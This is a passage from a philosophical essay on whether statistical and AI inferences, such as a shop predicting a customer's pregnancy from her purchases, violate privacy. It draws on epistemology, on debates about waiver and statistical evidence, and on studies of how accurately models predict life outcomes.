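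The dispute over jaws and eyeshadow matters for privacy mainly because it affects who is at risk, since a person whom a model outs is outed either way. Gelman and colleagues point out that the gay people on the dating website wanted others to know their orientation. If the model relies on how people who are open about being gay present themselves, it may be much less accurate for someone who hides his orientation, and he may have the most to lose. The same problem can affect any model that learns from people who disclosed a fact and applies the pattern to people who didn't. For example, a woman who joins a baby-shower registry may shop differently from one who is hiding her pregnancy.

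### Contested labels and checkable facts

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's criticism applies well to this study, whose ground-truth labels were only "gay" and "straight", leaving out bisexual people. It also applies to models of race, emotion or depression, where experts disagree about the right label or need much more evidence to assign it.

Pregnancy is different because it can be checked. Ana either is or isn't pregnant, and a birth would soon confirm or refute the due dates on Target's registry. A home town is also easy to check. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves praise AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins, because it learned from structures that biologists had worked out and shared over decades. A model can evidently find patterns that nobody specified in advance and still be reliable, provided that its ground truth is sound.

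Their criticism is also weaker against a language model that cites an explicit clue. When GPT-4 places a forum user in Melbourne because the user mentioned a hook turn, a reader can see why the clue is relevant and check whether other cities have hook turns. The stated reason may still be poor, as when the Priva-See app inferred that someone was a Democrat from how the neighbours had voted, but a reader who checks it can easily see the weakness.

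So the claim that everything reveals everything is false, or at least unproven. Privacy rules that depend only on the type of data are still inadequate, though. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI's ability to draw inferences poses an unprecedented challenge to such rules, and they want the rules to consider other factors too.

### Predicting what has not happened yet

Inferences about the future have been much less successful. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their households, such as school grades and material hardship, from years of interviews with more than 4,200 families. They submitted 160 models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The survey *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models explained about 23 percent of the variation in hardship, 19 percent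 in grades, and at most 6 percent in each of the other four outcomes.

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility by using data from the same families up to the child's ninth year to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. For the median outcome, the selected models accounted for 3 percent of the variation, and for 31 percent of outcomes they did no better than guessing the average for everybody. Height and weight were among the easiest to predict. Household income was also fairly predictable, with the models accounting for 53 percent of its variation. The researchers used standard methods and have not yet tested newer ones, so better predictions may be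 possible.

A Dutch competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), came closer to Ana's case. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used government registers covering the whole population, in which 15 percent of that age group had a child in that time. The best of their models identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but only 55 percent of the people it flagged had one. A language model trained on people's life histories did slightly worse.

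The best model built on a survey of 1,382 people had a positive predictive value of 91 percent and identified 66 percent of those who had a child. It was helped by births being more common in the survey group, but it still made smaller errors than the model built on government records when the researchers tested both on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they planned to have a child. A simple model that used only these stated plans did at least as well as 62 percent of the survey models in the competition. Control over disclosure evidently still matters, since people's stated plans were more informative than the government's records.

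Other recent work is more encouraging for those who want to predict lives. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on life events written out in ordinary language. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958. But some uncertainty will remain however good the models become. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and found that chance would cause some errors even if a model had everyone's age, partner status and intentions.

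None of this makes Ana's pregnancy hard to detect. Whether a woman will have a child in the next three years depends partly on events that haven't happened, but Ana is already fourteen weeks pregnant and her shopping has changed.

### Acting on a wrong answer

Wrong inferences also cause harm. If an employer got hold of the shop's list and quietly stopped promoting the women on it, the 490 who aren't pregnant would suffer along with the 160 who are. Few of the women would learn why. A woman who found out would have to discuss her reproductive health with her employer to clear the matter up.

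Kosinski and Wang point out that many countries criminalise gay sex and that some punish it with death. If the police in such a country used a model to find suspects, a straight man it flagged could be in as much danger as a gay man.

A system with a high error rate can still be useful to its owner. The shop's list is wrong about three women in four, but the share of pregnant women on it is twelve times the share in the customer base. That is accurate enough for a company mailing coupons, because a wasted coupon costs very little. Whether an inference is worth acting on depends on how much its mistakes would harm the person who acts, and much of the harm may fall on somebody else. Cantrell and colleagues note that agencies already use predictive models in child protection, criminal justice, education and medicine. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability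 in life outcome prediction tasks*, observe that predictions about people's lives often guide decisions even though they can be surprisingly inaccurate.

More accurate models would help the women who aren't pregnant, but they would expose more women like Ana. Kosinski and Wang doubt that any law or technology can fully prevent such exposure, and argue that gay people's safety will have to depend on human rights and a tolerant society. Tolerance would protect people whether or not the model was right about them. It would do less for Ana, who may face no hostility and just want to choose when to tell people.

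## Does a probable guess count as knowing?

Even with Ana's purchases, photos and posts, a shop can only estimate the probability that she is pregnant. In the earlier example with independent clues, the estimate rises from 25 percent to 84 percent and then to 99 percent as the shop adds each source. If privacy concerns what others *know*, it is unclear at which step Ana loses privacy, or whether she loses any.

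### How much an observer needs

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, took up this question rather late. In 2013 the philosophy journal *Episteme* published an important special issue, *Privacy, Secrecy, and Epistemology*. Two of its papers respond to David Matheson, who argued in 2007 that a person has privacy about a fact, relative to someone else, if and only if that other person does not know it.

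On Matheson's account, Ana keeps her privacy if the shop puts the chance that she is pregnant at 25 percent, because it plainly doesn't know that she is. The same presumably holds at 84 percent, where the shop would be wrong about one woman in six. At 99 percent, philosophers disagree about whether the shop knows.

Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, objects that less than knowledge can be enough. Suppose that Bill tells a secret to a compulsive liar, who for once speaks the truth and passes it on to John. John doesn't know the secret, since nobody can gain knowledge from such an unreliable source, but Bill no longer has full privacy from him. Blaauw therefore treats privacy as a matter of degree. It diminishes as the other person's hold on the fact gets stronger, from justified true belief up to certainty. (The example works best if John doesn't realise that he is talking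 to a liar. Otherwise he would have no reason to believe what he heard.)

Blaauw took the example from Don Fallis, who explains it differently. Fallis thinks that Bill loses privacy if the fact is causally connected in an appropriate way to John's belief. In this case, the fact led to Bill's confession, which reached John through the liar. Blaauw finds the causal requirement too restrictive and would let any epistemic relation count.

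On Blaauw's account, Ana loses some privacy at 84 percent and more at 99 percent. The 25 percent case is harder because the odds are still three to one against her being pregnant, so the shop isn't justified in believing that she is. But it has learned a good deal. Each of the three clues multiplies the odds by 16, so by that measure the first is as informative as the last. An account based only on beliefs leaves out what the shop learned from that first clue. Blaauw mentions that there may be relations weaker than justified true belief, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

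In the doctoral dissertation *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) proposes that people can have "credal privacy" as well as privacy about full beliefs. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. People sometimes have reason to worry when others have a high enough credence in a claim about their private affairs, even if those others would not say they believe it.

Munch doesn't say how high the credence must be, and a threshold alone would ignore how far the credence has moved because of information about the person, which is presumably what matters. Anyone who knows that 2 percent of the shop's customers are pregnant can have a credence of 0.02 that Ana is, but she has lost no privacy to them. The direction of the change also seems to matter. If a model lowers its estimate for a woman who isn't pregnant from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, its estimate becomes more accurate, but she will hardly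 feel exposed. Schneider (2025) offers an explanation in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*. People presume by default that a colleague isn't ill, depressed or the child of a murderer, and someone who merely confirms such a presumption takes away little or no privacy.

At the bottom of the scale, an observer may have the data without drawing any conclusion from it. Blaauw imagines a man who leaves his diary open on his desk, where his cleaner could read it but doesn't. Blaauw thinks the man's privacy is threatened but not diminished, just as jewels in an open safe are at risk but not stolen. Munch takes a similar view of surveillance by the NSA, an American intelligence agency.

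Ana's shopping records differ from a diary because they don't state her secret in words. Before Pole built his model, a curious employee could have read every receipt and learned nothing about pregnancy. Afterwards, the same receipts were more like a diary in a newly deciphered script. The threat to Ana's privacy can therefore grow even if the shop's records about her stay the same.

### Lucky guesses and confident mistakes

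Suppose that a colleague dreams that Ana is pregnant and wakes up convinced of it. The belief is true, but only by luck. Blaauw has a similar example, in which someone guesses correctly that a man killed his cat, and he concludes that the man's privacy is intact. (Schneider lists Blaauw among those who think a lucky guess can diminish privacy, but this example shows the opposite.)

Carissa Véliz, who wrote *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, disagrees. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (Hernández, 2025) reports her view that a lucky true belief can cause a loss of privacy if its consequences are indistinguishable from those of a justified one. The colleague might spread the news around the office, and Ana would have the same trouble as if he had seen her ultrasound print. Hernández replies that this confuses the descriptive question of whether privacy has been lost with the moral one. On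 her account, a loss requires a true belief with some epistemic merit, such as justification, a reliable process behind it or a causal link to the fact.

Hernández seems right about the dream. Ana's secret hasn't got out, since the colleague would have had the same dream if Ana weren't pregnant. But few inferences depend on luck alone. A manager who picks a name at random from the shop's list needs some luck to pick a pregnant woman, but much less than if he picked from all its customers.

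The shop is 99 percent sure that another customer, Bea, is pregnant, but she isn't. Most philosophers in this debate hold that privacy is *factive*, meaning that people can lose privacy only about things that are true. Blaauw compares cases like Bea's to an empty safe, from which nobody can steal anything. Klemens Kappel, another contributor to the special issue, imagines someone who breaks into his neighbour Adam's house and finds a letter from a neo-Nazi party. The intruder's German is poor, so he concludes that Adam is a member, but the letter rejects an application. Kappel thinks that the intruder has wronged Adam but has not reduced his privacy, because the belief is false.

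Schneider tests this view with an example. An employer opens an employee's medical letter without permission and learns that she has tested positive for Covid-19, which clearly violates her privacy. But suppose the test was a false positive. It would be strange if the laboratory's accuracy decided whether the employer had violated her privacy or only tried to, especially if nobody ever discovered the mistake.

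Someone who thinks privacy is factive can reply that the employer did learn two truths: that she took a test and that it came back positive. Schneider finds these too minor to explain the complaint. The reply is even weaker in Bea's case, because the shop already knew what she had bought and learned no further truth about her from the model, except perhaps the probability itself.

In a version of this puzzle, Munch asks whether a gay man has lost privacy if the evidence makes it extremely probable that he is not gay, and other people learn this. One could say no, because the evidence is misleading, or yes, because it is a fact about him that the evidence makes this probable. Munch leaves the question open.

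Schneider offers two ways to explain why false conclusions can wrong people. Those who want to keep the truth requirement can treat such cases as attempted violations, much as criminal law punishes attempted theft. A company that acted on the shop's whole list would then have violated the privacy of the women who are pregnant and attempted to violate that of the rest. Schneider prefers to relax the requirement, so that a false belief can diminish privacy if it is rational or rests on an authentic source. She points out that discrimination law protects people an employer mistakenly thinks belong to a minority, since they suffer the same treatment as actual members.

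This second proposal would protect Bea at 99 percent. But it would do little for most of the women the shop flagged by mistake, because at 25 percent it isn't rational to believe that any one of them is pregnant. Their complaint is better understood as being about careless treatment, or about the questions they may have to answer. Ruth Gavison and Véliz both note that false information can later lead to a loss of privacy. In Véliz's example, a woman facing rumours about her sex life defends herself by revealing that she is celibate. Schneider objects that many victims never hear what others believe about them, and so never have to defend themselves.

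Applied to Ana and Bea, the main accounts give these results:

| What diminishes privacy | Ana at 25% | Ana at 84% | Ana at 99% | Lucky guess about Ana | Bea at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Matheson) | No loss | No loss | Disputed | No loss | No loss |
| Justified true belief or better (Blaauw) | Little or none | Some loss | More loss | No loss | No loss |
| Belief with a causal link to the fact (Fallis) | Unclear | Loss if linked | Loss if linked | No loss | No loss |
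| Rational belief, even if false (Schneider) | No loss | Loss | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| High enough credence (Munch) | Depends on the threshold | Probable loss | Loss | Unclear | Open |

### The gatecrasher and the lottery ticket

The word "disputed" in the table comes from a puzzle about *statistical evidence*. Such evidence shows that a person belongs to a group in which an attribute is common, but nothing in it traces to that person's own case.

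The best-known example is L. Jonathan Cohen's, from 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who the gatecrashers are. They pick a man from the stands and sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Even so, it seems wrong to make him pay. If only ten people had paid, the probability would be 99 percent, and many people would still hesitate to hold him liable.

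Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such a case lacks *individualized evidence*, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness who says she saw the man climb the fence normally says so because he climbed it. The attendance figures have no such connection to what he did.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference in terms of *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if it would have been different had the fact been different. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence. The organisers' figures would have changed only from 499 payers to 500, and the organisers would have had about as much reason to sue him.

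Lotteries raise the same problem. In a large lottery with one winning ticket, the holder of any given ticket is almost certain to lose. Gao (2022) explains in *Probabilistic Analysis of Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle* that John Hawthorne denies she knows she will lose, while Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter say she does know. If Hawthorne is right, a high probability is not enough for knowledge, even when it is well above 99 percent. Together with Matheson's account, this would mean that a purely statistical profile does not reduce anyone's privacy, however accurate it is.

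Gao's own solution draws on *pragmatic encroachment*, the idea that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake. An awkward consequence for privacy is that those who lose least by being wrong would most easily count as knowing intimate facts about people. A shop that risks only a wasted coupon might count as knowing that Ana is pregnant, while a doctor with the same evidence, who has to decide whether to prescribe a dangerous drug, might not.

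The courtroom cases may not be about knowledge at all. The philosopher Adams argues that a state violates a defendant's right to security when it bases a legal judgment on statistics alone, and thinks this explanation suits legal and political practices especially well. A shop may owe its customers something different from what a court owes a defendant. Doubts about statistical evidence also protect the man at the rodeo from the organisers, but if the same doubts settled whether Ana had lost privacy, they would protect the shop rather than Ana.

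### Munch's comparison with an X-ray

Munch thinks the difference between the two kinds of evidence matters less for privacy than it may seem. Suppose Ana keeps her ultrasound print in a safe. One person points an X-ray device at the safe and sees the print, and another infers her pregnancy from her shopping. According to Munch's *symmetry thesis*, there need be no morally relevant difference between the two acts, at least when the evidence is about equally strong, so if the X-ray can violate her right to privacy, the inference can too.

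Munch has in mind simple inferences of this form: most women who buy these things are pregnant, Ana bought them, so Ana is probably pregnant. The shop's list would qualify only once the shop had added the photos. He accepts that such an inference may justify only a high credence, whereas seeing something can justify outright belief. He asks why violations of privacy are objectionable, then checks whether the same reasons apply when an observer can learn only that something is very probable.

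The reasons for protecting privacy do seem to apply to probable guesses. One common reason is that others may misuse what they find out, and an employer who doesn't want to promote pregnant women can act on an 84 percent probability. Another is the interest in self-presentation that Andrei Marmor describes. A colleague who is 99 percent sure that Ana is pregnant will look at her differently when she turns down a glass of wine, whether or not his belief counts as knowledge.

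The most direct reply is that the X-ray involves an intrusion and the inference may not. Mainz holds that legitimate steps from a legitimate starting point cannot end in a violation, and X-raying a stranger's safe is not a legitimate starting point. If Mainz is right, the two cases differ in how the evidence was obtained, regardless of how well it supports the conclusion. A separate question is whether Ana gave up enough by sharing her purchase data to make it a legitimate starting point for every conclusion the shop could draw.

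*To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), Munch's later paper with Mainz, offers another reply. It argues that people can lose privacy when someone perceives their personal matters, even if the observer forms no belief. In its example, a drunk man X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photo of her. He knows that he often hallucinates when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees. He gains no justified belief, but she has plainly lost privacy. Unlike someone who saw her scan, someone who infers that Ana is pregnant has not seen inside her body. An X-ray can therefore reduce privacy in a way that an inference doesn't. But this doesn't refute the symmetry thesis about the bare fact that she is pregnant, which both observers learn.

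A probability also arguably leaves Ana some room for denial. If a colleague only suspects, she can laugh it off and tell him the truth a month later, which she could hardly do if he had seen the print. She has real control over when to break the news at 25 percent, some at 84 percent, and very little at 99 percent. That last case supports Munch's claim that strong statistical evidence can do the same damage as direct observation.

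### Are Ana's own posts statistical evidence?

The puzzle may also not arise for some inferences that are called statistical. The man at the rodeo is in the stands whether he paid or not. But if Ana bought unscented lotion because pregnancy had made her sensitive to smells, her pregnancy helped cause the purchase. By Thomson's standard, the purchase could then be individualized evidence, even though Pole needed statistics to discover what such purchases indicate.

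Whether the shop knows she is pregnant depends on why she bought the lotion. If she has used it for years because of a skin condition, the shop would have concluded she was pregnant even if she weren't, so it is right only by luck. The shop can't tell from the receipt why she bought it. But it knows its test flags only 5 percent of women who aren't pregnant, so a typical pregnant woman on the list probably wouldn't be there if she weren't pregnant.

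How sensitive evidence is to a fact therefore doesn't determine how probable it makes that fact. Purchases alone are fairly sensitive evidence of pregnancy, but because the base rate is so low, they leave the probability at 25 percent. The figures in the second version of the rodeo case make it 99 percent probable that the man didn't pay, but they are hardly sensitive to whether he did. A shop can increase both sensitivity and probability by collecting more clues that pregnancy itself produces.

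The distinction is clearer when the evidence is something a person wrote. When Ana asks her running group about gentler routes, she is probably asking because she is pregnant, and a language model that infers this is interpreting something she did. The model learned from other people's text what such a question might mean, but the question is still evidence about Ana, just as an X-ray of a broken arm is evidence about that arm even though the radiologist learned from thousands of other patients what a fracture looks like. Likewise, the forum user whom GPT-4 placed in Melbourne would probably not have complained about a hook turn if they had lived in Leeds.

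But a model can mix the two kinds of evidence without making this obvious. It might use Ana's question along with the facts that she is 31 and recently married. Those facts would be the same if she weren't pregnant, and they are equally good evidence about any other newlywed of 31. The Priva-See app used similar evidence when it guessed a person's party from the neighbours' votes. One could test for this by removing the question about routes and running the model again. If it still predicted "pregnant" with the same confidence, her question would have made no difference to the result.

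So a model's inference can amount to knowledge even though models work with statistics. Someone who reads a well-supported inference from Ana's posts may come to know that she is pregnant in the same way as a perceptive friend would. The lottery puzzle is most relevant to profiles built from age, address and other group memberships. Even these are harder to dismiss given Sarah Moss's argument that people can have *probabilistic knowledge*, so that an observer might know that Ana is probably pregnant without knowing that she is. On Matheson's account, Ana could then lose privacy at a probability of 84 percent, provided that the probability itself counts as a personal fact about her.

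### When nobody holds the belief

All these accounts assume an observer with a mind. In Mainz's example, a data scientist uses a computer to infer how his neighbour votes, then reads the answer and comes to believe it. Suppose instead that the shop's computer scores Ana, chooses her coupons and prints them, and no employee ever sees her name. If the computer has no beliefs and perceives nothing, the epistemic accounts imply that her privacy is intact, however accurate the score.

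One way to avoid this result is to look for the belief outside employees' minds. People naturally say that a company knows its customers' addresses, although no employee has memorised them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with a failing memory can have beliefs stored in a notebook, if he relies on it as others rely on their memories. Perhaps a company's records could play a similar role. But the man had accepted what he wrote down, and Clark and Chalmers thought that this might be part of what makes it his belief. Nobody at the shop has accepted that Ana is pregnant. Responding to information is also too loose a test for belief, since a thermostat would then believe that the room is cold.

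Whether it matters that no person believes Ana is pregnant depends on why she wanted privacy. If she dislikes the thought of people discussing her body, an unread score does her little harm, and she may reasonably prefer it to a colleague's suspicion. If she fears losing a promotion or paying more for insurance, it makes no difference to her whether a manager believes she is pregnant or a program automatically lowers her ranking. An automatic decision may even be worse, because she has nobody to persuade that it was a mistake.

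Marmor would say that this second fear is not directly about privacy. He accepts that employers and insurers may abuse medical information, but considers preventing this abuse an additional interest. Munch disagrees, and thinks the risk of abuse is part of what can make a violation of privacy wrong, even when the violator finds nothing. He cites Thomas Scanlon's example of a man who buys rat poison to kill his wife. Buying rat poison harms nobody, but this man already does wrong because the purchase is a step in his plan. By the same reasoning, a company can wrong Ana by computing her score to use against her, even before anyone has read it or any program has acted on it.

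The example doesn't show that every unread score is wrong, since many companies have no such plan. But someone can learn a score at any time, for instance if an employee looks up a neighbour or a hacker copies the database. People can also learn the inferred fact from what the company does. The father in the Target story never saw a pregnancy score but, in Duhigg's account, found out that his daughter was pregnant after looking at the coupons.

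## Does sharing data give up the right over what follows from it?

Whether or not a pregnancy score counts as knowledge, the shop can answer Ana's complaint by pointing out that she gave it the data. She chose to use the store card, just as she chose to post the photo and ask the running group about gentler routes. If the right to privacy is a right to control, perhaps she exercised it by sharing these things and has no claim left over what people conclude from them.

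Philosophers use the term *waiver* for an act by which a person gives up a right against others. Someone who invites a guest into her house waives the right to keep him out of it, but not the right to keep him out of her desk drawers. The shop's defence works only if Ana's waiver covered the conclusions as well as the data.

### Reasonable control

In Andrei Marmor's version of the control account, which *Marmor on Privacy* (2014) quotes at length, the right to privacy protects only a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves to others. Ana may want her sister to see her as an expectant mother while her manager still sees her as a candidate for promotion. It is easy to caricature this as a right to decide everything that others know about us, which nobody could have, since any stranger on the bus can see how tall we are.

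To manage this, she must be able to predict what her actions will reveal, and to whom. Marmor therefore thinks that people need a reasonably predictable environment, and that someone violates their right by manipulating that environment without adequate justification in a way that significantly reduces their control. For example, if a person normally reveals Y to A by doing X, someone could secretly arrange for X to reveal Y to B as well, or to reveal a further fact, W, to A.

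Ana's shopping seems to fit this description. She thinks that paying with her card (X) reveals to the shop (A) that she bought lotion (Y). Once the shop has Pole's model, the same payment also reveals that she is probably pregnant (W).

One could object that Pole manipulated nothing, since pregnant women were already buying more unscented lotion and he only learned to recognise the pattern. But Marmor doesn't think a violation requires trickery. He imagines a government that openly announces it will record every phone call. Anyone who wants to speak privately with a friend in Chicago can still fly there, but Marmor thinks the policy would violate callers' rights because it leaves them too little control over an important part of life. If he is right, how much control Target's customers had left matters more than whether Target acted by stealth.

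Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, agrees that privacy is about control but objects that Marmor's version protects too much. Suppose you email friends abroad that you have fallen in love. To make your life difficult, your housemate has hacked the email provider so that nobody can read the message. He has badly reduced your control over how you present yourself, but nobody has learned anything about you, so it would be odd to say he violated your privacy.

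Menges's remedy is to define control by a person's desires instead of her choices. In his view, a flow of information is up to her if it expresses her "deep self", meaning her stable desires for things she wants for their own sake. Others infringe her right when they make personal information about her flow in a way that doesn't express those desires. The housemate doesn't make any information flow, so he doesn't infringe this right. The shop probably does, because Menges counts reading someone's unsent email as making information flow, on the grounds that the information goes from unknown to known. Inferring Ana's pregnancy has the same effect, and nothing she cares about prompted it. Menges leaves real cases for later work, though, and his account may cover too much. A colleague who works out from Ana's yawns that she slept badly would seem to infringe her right too, unless she wanted him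 to know.

### The picture on the table

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 essay is the best support for the shop's position. According to Pomona College course notes on the essay, she thinks people have a right not to be looked at, which they waive by walking down the street but not by moving about at home.

Thomson imagines a picture that its owner has a right to keep from view. He might invite someone to look at it, force her to look, or simply let people look if they like. He might also absent-mindedly leave it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it, or where nobody could be expected to know that it belonged to anyone. Thomson holds that he has waived his right in all five cases, including the two in which he never meant to. (Mainz, retelling the example, has the visitor go to some trouble to *see* the picture, which makes the waiver much harder to believe.)

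Thomson did not discuss inference here, but Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, extend her reasoning to inference before attacking that reasoning. If the picture is a school photograph, a viewer might be able to tell which school it was, who the owner's friends were and how happy he looked. It would be strange if the owner had waived his right over the picture but kept a right over what anyone can tell from it. By the same reasoning, when Ana left her receipts at the till, she would have waived her right over what anyone can infer from them.

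Thomson also thinks the right concerns how people find things out. In a passage that Mainz quotes, she denies that anyone can violate a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". So Ana would have to identify something the shop did wrong in reaching its conclusion.

### Samaritans Radar

Rumbold and Wilson start from the case of Radar, a web app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline. Twitter users could sign up to have Radar scan the public tweets of everyone they followed and alert them to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. Samaritans did not tell the people who wrote the tweets or ask for their consent. The charity said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Critics started a petition within a couple of days, and Samaritans took the app down for good nine days after the launch.

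Rumbold and Wilson think the charity misunderstood waiver. A person can only waive a right intentionally, so a driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car hasn't given the car away. An accident can, however, make some duties impossible to fulfil. If the neighbours quarrel so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you have no duty not to hear. But you can still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said, so Rumbold and Wilson think you ought to. Thomson, discussing a similar quarrel, thought that stopping to listen would be at worst "Not Nice".

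They apply the same test to inference, so a person waives her right over a conclusion only if she intended to make that conclusion public. In Ana's case, the test gives the following results.

| Information | Example | Does her right still cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept private | The ultrasound print in her safe | Yes |
| Made public on purpose | The photo of the birthday dinner | No, she waived it |
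| Made public by accident | The print, if it is visible in the background of the photo | Yes |
| Inferred from a deliberate post, as she intended | Her pregnancy, from a post about choosing a cot | No, she waived it |
| Inferred from a deliberate post, against her intention | Her pregnancy, from the question about gentler routes | Yes |
| Inferred from something she revealed by accident | Her due date, from the print in the background | Yes |

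Rumbold and Wilson give the example of Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her own genetic code online under her name, unaware that it reveals the disorder. Brian, a researcher, spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. It seems clear that he wrongs her. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe her right to privacy if he met her at a party and set about deducing her illness from the stories she told, even if he kept the answer to himself.

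This is less severe than it sounds. Holmes infringes her right only if he has reason to think she wants to keep the fact private. People also aren't at fault for conclusions they can't avoid. If a friend says they spent the summer training as a chef and then serves you a terrible coq au vin, you can't help concluding that they didn't. Rumbold and Wilson also distinguish infringing a right from violating it, since an infringement can be justified. If your sister has lost her job, for example, it may be right to tell the family so that they can help her.

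Radar is a harder case for their view than they suggest. They would let researchers detect flu from tweets, partly because people who tweet about their symptoms evidently don't mind others knowing. Someone who tweets that he can't see the point of going on has also chosen to tell his followers something, and the app may only have drawn a follower's attention to it. The chance of preventing a suicide is also about as good a justification for an infringement as there could be. The case against Radar is strongest where it found a pattern in tweets that meant little individually, or alerted a follower who wished the writer harm.

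### The Inference Principle

Mainz sides with the shop but does not commit himself to Thomson's view of waiver. He claims that people may infer anything from information they hold legitimately, and he calls this the Inference Principle.

He argues from cases. Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and sends him pictures. Smith doesn't know what dialysis implies, and he would rather Tom didn't know about his kidneys. Tom reasons as follows:

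- (α) Smith is on dialysis.
- (β) If someone is on dialysis, that person has dysfunctional kidneys.
- (γ) So Smith has dysfunctional kidneys.

Smith told Tom the first fact, and Tom read the second in a textbook. Tom hardly seems to violate Smith's right by putting them together. The case of Tim, a data scientist who infers how his neighbour Jones votes, is closer to Ana's. Jones likes to tell Tim about his pickup truck, and Tim finds from public data that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his vote to himself and had no idea that his truck was evidence of it. Mainz thinks that Tim violates no right either.

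Mainz's general argument is that legitimate steps from a legitimate starting point cannot end in a violation. This resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that if people start from a just distribution of goods and every later step is just, the resulting distribution is also just. Mainz's version implies that an inference is illegitimate only if somebody obtained one of its premises illegitimately.

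This argument is weaker than the cases. Drawing the conclusion is one of the steps, and Rumbold and Wilson say this step can be objectionable. Harmless steps can also add up to something harmful. Anyone may glance at a woman in the street, but a man who takes every opportunity to do so for a month is stalking her. Rumbold and Wilson describe a program called Creepy, which mapped the locations attached to a person's tweets and photos. Each location was already public, but the map showed clusters around the person's home and workplace.

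Mainz also appeals to the idea that information is "closed under entailment", and concludes that someone who waives her right over some information waives it over anything inferred from it. But Tom's conclusion follows from α and β together, and Smith supplied only α. In Ana's case the conclusion isn't entailed, since people also buy lotion for dry skin. Mainz says it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive, but a waiver can't extend by entailment to a conclusion that isn't entailed.

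His replies to Rumbold and Wilson are stronger. He borrows one from Munch, who points out that if consent is an act of communication, what people communicate can differ from what they intend. Suppose a patient mishears a nurse asking whether students may watch, and nods. The students seem entitled to stay, so people can probably waive a right by accident. But the patient's nod expressed consent, whereas a customer who buys lotion doesn't tell the shop that it may try to work out whether she is pregnant.

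Mainz also objects to what Rumbold and Wilson's view would demand. Suppose Tim already knows what pickup trucks indicate, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from drawing the conclusion. Mainz argues that, on their view, Tim would have some obligation to look away when Jones drives home, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, even though Jones is eager to tell him. Rumbold and Wilson could answer that this is too much to ask. Mainz replies that a demanding duty, such as a duty to give to charity, normally lapses only after someone has done a good deal to fulfil it, so Tim would still have to make some effort.

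This is a problem for a theory about neighbours, though Rumbold and Wilson object to efforts to work out a secret, and requiring people to try to avoid learning one goes further. It is a much smaller problem for a theory about companies, because Target could have avoided its inference by not asking Pole to make it. The same goes for Mainz's complaint that, on Rumbold and Wilson's view, merely having a thought could violate someone's rights, since Pole did much more than have a thought.

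A footnote in Mainz's paper matters most for Ana. Suppose Tom had asked Smith about the dialysis, knowing what the answer would let him conclude and that Smith neither realised this nor wanted it. Mainz says Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the Inference Principle wouldn't apply. A store card scheme looks rather similar once the model is running. Target linked purchases to individual customers before Pole built anything, so the principle might still apply to his first list. But from then on, the company was recording purchases it knew were revealing, without the women knowing this. A shop could answer that it has to record sales anyway, for refunds and stock, and that it never asked Ana anything.

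The dispute therefore depends heavily on the word "legitimately". If it rules out only things like theft, the principle permits Tom's trick, which Mainz doesn't want to defend. If it also rules out gathering data for inferences that people don't expect and would refuse, the principle permits far less than it seems to. Whether data was collected legitimately would then depend partly on what people intended, which is Rumbold and Wilson's concern.

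### What Ana could have foreseen

Ana might have realised that asking for gentler routes would invite speculation, but hardly anyone would expect a zinc supplement to do so. Mainz suggests that people should sometimes have been more careful, since many now know that companies make inferences from what they share online. But Ana can know this without knowing which inferences they make, so she can't be careful about anything in particular.

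Rumbold and Wilson don't think people lose their rights by being careless. They admit that Annabel may seem daft for not realising that a genetic code could reveal a genetic disorder, but they think she keeps her right, just as the driver who left her keys in the car keeps her right to the car. The test is whether the observer had reason to think that the person wanted to keep the fact private. Target's marketers had reason to think so, as their question to Pole shows.

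This test can fail to protect people with unusual wishes about privacy. A married Orthodox Jewish woman may consider a photo of herself with her hair down very private, while an English villager who passes it around sees nothing private in it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that observers should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with different norms, but this won't help if the observers have never heard of the norm.

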